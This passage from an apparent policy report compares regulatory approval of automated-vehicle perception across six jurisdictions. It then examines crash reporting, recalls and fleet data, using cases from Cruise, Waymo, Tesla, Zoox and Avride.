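The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR, but wanted the United States to develop objective metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. These would make the decision more predictable, but they would be no better at catching such a rare fault unless they involved thousands of encounters. It would be more useful to require companies to state, for each condition, how many pedestrians they tested the detector on and how many it missed. Regulators would not have to agree on a limit on misses first, and assessors could compare companies.

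### Six sets of rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rules | Legal test of safety | Number for perception | Who checks before release | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | None | National approval authority | Monitor, report, store data |
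| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable safety risk | No miss rate; suggests at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | National approval authority | Monitor and report |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not yet fully in use) | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | None in the Act | Transport secretary | Keep meeting the test; cooperate with inspectors |
| US federal law | Meets the vehicle standards; no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | None for an ADS | The company itself | Report crashes, recall defective cars |
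| California | Company is satisfied that the car is safe | No miss rate | State motor vehicle department reviews the application | Report safety defects |
| China | Mandatory standards in preparation | Depends on the new standards | Ministry for Level 3 models, cities for robotaxis | Depend on the permit |

### The European Union

The EU's own law for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), sets out how national authorities approve them. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Under the 2022 text, a risk is unreasonable if people in and around the vehicle are in more danger than they would be with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service.

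Unlike the UN rules, the EU regulation suggests a numerical criterion, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. This criterion appears in a footnote in the annexes and is only indicative. The company may use another measure if it can justify it.

The taxi would far exceed this figure. If one in ten of the pedestrians it fails to brake for dies, one such failure every 10,000 hours of night driving means 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. If a quarter of the taxi's driving is at night, the rate over all hours is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 25 times the criterion. A European assessor who knows the night-time miss rate can therefore compare its effect with a figure in the law. But the regulation contains no such figure for the detector, so the assessor first has to get the miss rate from the company and do this calculation.

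The authority's own tests are unlikely to expose a fault like the taxi's. When the regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, complained that the tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists too little for a law that allows driving in cities. More pedestrian tests would still be worth adding because they would expose cruder faults.

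Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system. If the EU then keeps its indicative figure, European assessors will have stronger grounds for refusing a car than under the UN text alone.

### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself "safely and legally". Driving "safely" means driving to an acceptably safe standard, and the Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

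The word "careful" makes this test stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act does not specify a miss rate, so whether the taxi passes depends on the safety principles and the evidence the government demands.

The Act's main advantage in this example is its penalties. A company that withholds safety information from the government or gives false information may be committing a crime, as may the senior manager responsible. If the engineers have counted the night-time misses, hiding the result therefore puts their managers at risk of prosecution. The penalties have much less effect if nobody has counted the misses, because the company has no result to hide.

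In 2025, the government announced that it would allow small pilot services with permits from spring 2026 and bring the full system into use in the second half of 2027.

### The United States and the Tesla Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. The regulator, NHTSA, can check compliance afterwards. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to a legal review by Inside Global Tech. The pedestrian tests in the federal standard FMVSS 127 cover emergency braking and do not apply until 2029 at the earliest.

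NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its regulatory notices had dealt more with vehicle design than with how well the automated driving system drives. The notices were mainly about how standards written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals should apply to cars without them. The agency has since examined 81 standards with this question in mind, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

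On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis without steering wheels, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them under all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query is meant to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without manual controls.

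The notice does not mention perception because NHTSA can audit a certification only against existing standards, and none of them covers how well an ADS detects people. A company could honestly certify the hypothetical taxi and pass an audit of its paperwork. NHTSA can also act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, but it has to learn of the defect first, which for the taxi would probably happen only after a crash.

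Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN rules into federal regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, which suits a braking test but not a judgement about a safety case. To get around this, the Alliance suggests putting duties to document and report into ordinary regulations and keeping the standards for things that NHTSA can measure. Those regulations could include a duty to report miss rates by condition.

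For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the new guidance may include chapters on safety cases and the abilities an automated driving system should have. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with federal ones.

### California

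States regulate some of what federal rules don't cover. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit for each stage: testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. A company that charges passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

Under rules that California adopted in 2018, a company applying for a permit for public use must describe where and when the car can drive, summarise its tests, and certify that, based on those tests, it is satisfied the car is safe. The DMV can ask questions, refuse the permit or suspend it later. This lets someone outside the company ask about pedestrians at night, which federal law does not. But the legal test is whether the company itself is satisfied, and it might sincerely be satisfied after looking only at its overall miss rate of one in 20,000, without checking the rate for pedestrians at night.

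In April 2025, the DMV proposed revising its rules to require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. At 25 mph, that is 2,000 hours. If 500 of those hours are at night, the taxi has a 5% chance of failing to brake for someone on a collision course during the test. In a busy city, it would also pass thousands of other pedestrians in those 500 hours, enough to reveal the fault if the company labels and checks the recordings. Mileage helps mainly by adding pedestrians to the data, so it would be better to require a minimum number of checked pedestrians at night than a minimum distance.

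### China

China helped write the GTR and is now drafting stricter national rules based on it. On 26 June 2026, the industry ministry announced that it was speeding up work on mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems than the GTR does, and will require better training and information for users to prevent misuse.

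Until these standards apply, who grants permission depends on the kind of vehicle. In December 2025, the ministry approved the first two Level 3 car models for use on limited stretches of road. City governments issue permits for robotaxis, so whether anyone in China would find the taxi's fault depends on the city.

More detailed standards could change that, but only if they require the right evidence. Requiring a car to stop for a dummy in the dark would have the same weakness as the American and European track tests. The taxi's flaw would probably show up if companies had to report results for thousands of different pedestrians at night, and China has enough robotaxis in service to supply the recordings.

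### Monitoring and updates after approval

Every regime in the table relies partly on evidence from after release, but a missed pedestrian is hard to notice from inside the car. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The research used human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

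Calculating these indicators requires the other road user's position. If the taxi's detector never reports a pedestrian, its software calculates no distance or time to collision, so the indicators don't distinguish a near miss from an empty road. To find such cases, a company has to check recordings with a separate detector or a sensor that the taxi does not use for driving.

The stored data are more useful after a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters agreed that the GTR should require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A recording that long would have covered the whole failure in Tempe, but images alone would not have shown how the software's labels changed.

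In the United States, companies report crashes to NHTSA under its standing order. NHTSA has asked to renew this reporting for three years in a shorter form that focuses on safety-critical information. NHTSA would learn of a fault in a driverless taxi from these reports only after the taxi had hit people.

Regulators also have to decide whether software updates need new approval. Suppose the taxi launches with a good detector, but an update a year later introduces the night-time misses. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how companies manage their AI, including how they control changes, so that regulators would not have to re-approve each new version of a model. This would avoid long delays for updates that fix dangerous faults. But the audit should at least confirm that the company repeats its night-time count before every release.

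## What crashes, recalls and fleet data show after release

If nobody measures how often a driverless taxi misses pedestrians at night, the problem will probably be discovered when the taxi hits someone. In the United States, the company then has to report the crash, federal investigators may look for a software defect, and a recall may follow. These steps produce public documents, which are often the only outside evidence of what a company's perception software did. The documents also help distinguish missed objects from other faults, such as those that make a car hit an object it has correctly detected.

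### Which crashes companies must report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies to a list of car makers, suppliers and robotaxi companies. They have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. The duties are lighter for driver assistance (Level 2) than for an automated driving system (ADS):

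| Outcome | Driver assistance (Level 2) | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage above about $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the car hit a vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
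| No contact and no damage | No report | No report |

Vulnerable road users include people in wheelchairs. A crash also counts if the car contributed to it without touching anyone, for example by braking and causing another driver to swerve into a cyclist. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, even if its only source is an unconfirmed media report.

Until 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash and had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. It expects the 2025 changes to cut yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

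The change to the towing rules matters more than the five-day wait, which does little harm. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises NHTSA for no longer requiring a report when a car with driver assistance needs towing but the crash meets none of the other criteria. A car that fails to detect a stopped trailer can hit it hard enough to need towing without deploying an airbag, and NHTSA may now never learn of the crash.

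The public sees less than NHTSA does because a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. An outsider would most need these items to work out why a car missed an object. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from records with such gaps.

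Calculating a crash rate from the reports also requires knowing how far the cars drove. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports a monthly record of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That could mean the system is getting worse, or just that people are using it more.

### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's defect investigators usually start with a preliminary evaluation, collecting reports of similar crashes and sending the company questions. If they still suspect a defect, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a more in-depth technical review. The case ends when NHTSA closes it or the company recalls the product. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies nearly always start one themselves, and can do so without an investigation.

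Recalled driverless cars rarely have to go to a garage. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox told NHTSA five days later, searched its records for similar events and found none. Its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, Zoox sent new software to all the affected cars in use on public roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the recall covers 105 vehicles whose software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox owns all of them, so it had no customers to notify.

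This was a perception failure, but detection benchmarks wouldn't count it as a missed object because they don't score smoke. Smoke can still hide firefighters, hoses and vehicles. Zoox left the cause section of the form blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software failed to recognise it as a danger.

The car didn't hit anything, so the standing order did not require a report. NHTSA learned of the event because Zoox operates under an exemption programme with its own reporting requirement. A company outside that programme could have had the same failure and fixed it without telling anyone.

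It is much harder to show that an update works than to release it. Suppose a fleet has had one such event in 500,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, it would have to drive 1.5 million hours without another to show at 95% confidence that the new rate is lower than one in 500,000 hours. Engineers can get an answer sooner by replaying the recording and simulating variants of the scene, but that shows only that they have fixed the cases they thought of. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*, reports an investigation into whether a 2025 recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, worked. (That recall concerned how the cars behave around stopped school buses, and it isn't known to involve a missed object.)

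### Cruise: a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash for the lawyers Cruise hired to investigate. The taxi had detected the woman before the first collision, but the software then lost track of her and mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Cruise's design called for the car to clear the road after a minor side impact. One of the side cameras showed her legs while she was under the car, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive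 human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Tracking and planning both failed. As in Tempe, the software did not use information it had about a person a moment earlier. If a car loses sight of a pedestrian who was touching it, it should assume that she is still there. Benchmarks don't test this. The usual datasets contain no people lying under the recording car. Even if they did, a person there might have no lidar points, and the scoring rules would then exclude her.

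In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. The change made the planner cautious in a situation where perception is unreliable, which is often the quickest remedy, and it did not require a better detector. A stationary car can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, but after contact with a person those risks are clearly worth accepting.

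The case also exposed a weakness in the reporting system, because Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the woman. Anyone who read only those reports would have concluded that a human driver caused the crash and that the taxi had stopped. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

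### Waymo: a pole, gates and chains

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. Lidar easily picks up large, solid objects like poles. In its recall report, filed in June for 672 cars, Waymo attributed the crash to the low damage score its software had assigned the pole and to a map that did not mark a hard road edge there, rather than to a failure to detect the pole.

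A damage score estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A planner needs some such estimate so that the car doesn't keep braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The crash resulted from a failure in planning, so a detector with perfect recall would not have prevented it. Waymo corrected the scores for poles and similar objects and added the road edge to its map.

An earlier recall concerned a prediction error. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle. Again the cars had detected the object, but their software mispredicted where it would go. Every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how the next driver would react.

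The collisions with gates and chains are closer to true missed detections. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo recalled 1,212 cars a year later. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had pointed out that a competent driver would be expected to avoid such objects.

Sensing and detection most likely failed, as the earlier example of a chain in an occupancy map suggests. But the public documents don't rule out that the cars detected some of the barriers and planned a path through them anyway, as happened with the pole.

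Waymo had released the corrected software by November 2024, half a year before the recall, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It was useful because it put the defect on record. NHTSA closed the investigation two months after the recall.

### Tesla: driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is, despite its name, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software, called a degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

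In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla did not report the fatal crash until 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, it began work on an update to the warning system.

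NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, two of which it learned of from Tesla rather than from crash reports or the media. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

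First, glare or dust degraded the camera images (sensing), then the software lost or never found the vehicle ahead (detection or tracking), and finally the monitor did not give the driver enough time to take over. NHTSA's formal allegation concerns only the monitor. That makes sense for driver assistance, where a miss is tolerable if the driver knows the cameras are impaired. In a robotaxi with the same cameras, the miss itself would be the defect because there would be no driver to warn.

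Tesla's own analysis suggests that the updated warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company said that it had a better remedy, which was to read the camera sensors directly and so eliminate the effect of glare. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had installed the warning system update, or in which cars.

The count of nine is also probably too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first phase, and includes six more recent incidents that may be related.

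On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what a safety case for a perception system ought to contain:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and at which it classifies one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured stretch of road comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from then to the warning
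- the number of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility monitor, with the thresholds used
- how many of the training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust
- whether changes that reduced false braking led to more misses

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of a visibility warning for drivers from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

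Tesla's answers could allow the first comparison of how far a system with millions of users can detect objects in different weather, although the company can ask NHTSA to keep the answers confidential. The request also shows how late regulators get such figures under American law, since Tesla had been selling camera-only cars for five years by July 2026.

The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its reply on false braking. The analysis was still open at that point. These documents support the finding that the system missed vehicles in conditions drivers meet regularly and often failed to detect its own loss of visibility. They don't establish that a camera-only system is defective in itself.

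### Avride: the crashes that the recall leaves out

Avride runs about 200 test cars in Texas, each with an operator behind the wheel. Some carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. After watching the videos, the agency reported in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) that cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles that were stopped or entering the lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

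One of the objects was a dumpster at the edge of a road in Dallas. According to a copy of Avride's filing, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a car travelling at 17 mph scraped its right side along the dumpster's left side in December 2025. The detector could have missed the dumpster completely, if it stuck out only slightly into the car's path, which would be a detection failure. The detector could also have placed the dumpster's box too far to the right, say by half a metre, which is the kind of box error that USC and EC-IoU penalise. Or the box may have been correct and the planner left too little room, which would be a planning failure. Telling these apart requires the logged boxes, which the public report doesn't include.

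Avride filed a recall covering 223 systems on 19 August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane without leaving enough room. Avride had fixed this with three updates released between January and March, before the investigation began, and a further update warns the operator of a possible collision. The company describes the cause as inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the software carried out "with high confidence". This suggests a planning fault, possibly with errors in predicting other vehicles' movements, but the description is too vague to be sure.

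The recall report does not mention stationary objects or vehicles stopped ahead. Avride may have fixed those faults separately or may not consider them defects, so the recall does not show that everything NHTSA saw in the videos has been remedied. The safest conclusion is that the lane-change fault has a documented fix and the dumpster crash has no public explanation.

The operators were supposed to prevent crashes and failed to prevent 16, so the software must have made at least that many dangerous errors. The number of other errors that operators corrected in time is not public, although Avride's review drew on records of near misses and disengagements, which occur when an operator takes over or the system gives up control.

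### How often robotaxis hit pedestrians

Individual crashes show how a system fails, but measuring how often it fails requires crash and mileage data from the same fleet. Waymo publishes more of both than its competitors.

Waymo's main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than the human benchmark, which comes from police records for similar roads in the same cities.

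The percentages are based on small numbers of crashes. If human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 50 crashes over the same distance, a 92% reduction would mean that the robotaxis did so in four. Four crashes would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 80% to 98%, which would still clearly favour the robotaxis.

Critics object that the researchers work for Waymo, which also chose the benchmark. They also question the study's estimate of unreported crashes, which it adds because police records leave out many minor injuries. The estimate makes up about a third of the total but matters little, since a 92% reduction would still be about 88% without it. A stronger objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The UK's "careful and competent" driver would hit fewer pedestrians, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

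Insurance claims offer a partial check, because claimants have good reason to report injuries. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have led to about 26 over the same distance. If 26 is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 72% to 99%. The claims cover everyone hurt, not only pedestrians. Waymo staff helped write this study too.

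Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. US pedestrian deaths support his argument. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, when Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, which is one death per 440 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. The requirement is smaller on city streets, which are more dangerous for pedestrians than the national average, but 56.7 million miles is still far too few.

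Neither Tesla's figures nor California's testing reports give a pedestrian injury rate comparable to Waymo's. Tesla publishes the distance that cars using FSD travel between serious collisions, but a human supervises the car, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. California requires companies that test there to report their miles and disengagements each year.

### Why a low crash rate can hide many misses

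A car usually hits a pedestrian only when the two are on a collision course, the car doesn't respond in time, and the pedestrian doesn't get out of the way. A fleet's crash rate depends on all three conditions, while a miss rate measures only how often the detector misses a pedestrian, which is one reason a car might not respond in time.

Assume that Waymo's cars averaged 25 mph and, as in the earlier example, met a pedestrian on a collision course once every ten hours. In 56.7 million miles, that makes about 227,000 such encounters. If the cars hit four pedestrians because the software missed them, the miss rate depends on how many other people got clear by themselves:

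| Share of missed pedestrians who get clear | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 90% | 40 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 99% | 400 | 1 in 570 |

Every row has the same crash count, but the miss rate varies by a factor of 100. This matters when the fleet moves to faster roads or to places with more children, where fewer people get out of the way in time. Crashes could then multiply even though the detector is no worse than before.

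Some crashes happen even when the software detects the pedestrian. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its software detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, the crash was not a detection failure, but it is still unclear whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

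Injury crash rates leave out missed obstacles when nobody is hurt, as in Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains. Yet the same weakness in detection could kill someone sitting behind a thin barrier or a cyclist carrying something the lidar barely picks up.

Fleet averages also can't show whether a detector fails more often for people who make up a small share of road users. If one in 1,000 of these encounters involved a wheelchair user, the fleet would have met 227 wheelchair users on a collision course. A detector that missed 1% of them would add about two failures, too few to distinguish from chance. The miles also come from many software versions, not only the current one.

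Crash rates can still rule out large faults. The hypothetical taxi from the last section misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at night. If it did a quarter of its driving at night, it would have failed to brake for a person on a collision course about 57 times over the same distance. Only four pedestrian crashes would be strong evidence against a fault of that size, unless nearly everyone had got out of the way. No track test or pre-release drive provides evidence nearly that strong, so fleet data belong in every safety case once they exist.

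### What near misses and disengagements could add

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a company can detect a change in them much sooner. It could count how often its system first detects a pedestrian on an open street when the car is already too close to stop. If the fleet records 400 of these late detections a month and the count rises to 500 after an update, chance would not easily explain the increase. A 25% increase in crashes would not be noticeable if the fleet had only four in several years.

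The count would also reveal which step failed, because each recording shows when the sensors first registered the person, when the detector drew a box, and when the car began to brake. The count would leave out pedestrians the detector never drew a box around, so the company would still need the separate check of recordings described in the last section.

Published totals of disengagements are less useful. Companies have different rules for when an operator should take over, and one that trains its operators to be cautious will look worse than one that lets the car get into dangerous situations. Test routes also differ, and a driverless fleet has no operator to take over. The individual events are valuable if engineers simulate what the car would have done without the takeover and check whether it had detected the object ahead. Counting the takeovers that prevented a collision with an undetected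 object would directly measure dangerous misses.

NHTSA could ask for these counts. Its order covers only crashes, but the agency states in the order that it will also consider information on other incidents, and Zoox's report of the smoke shows that a duty to report events without a crash can work. The main argument against such a duty is that companies would define near misses to suit themselves, and those that looked hardest would report the most. A common definition would help with the first problem. For example, a near miss could be any case in which the first box for a pedestrian in the car's path appears within the stopping distance. For the second, NHTSA could require companies to report how many hours of recordings they checked, so that a low count based on little checking would not be mistaken for a good result.
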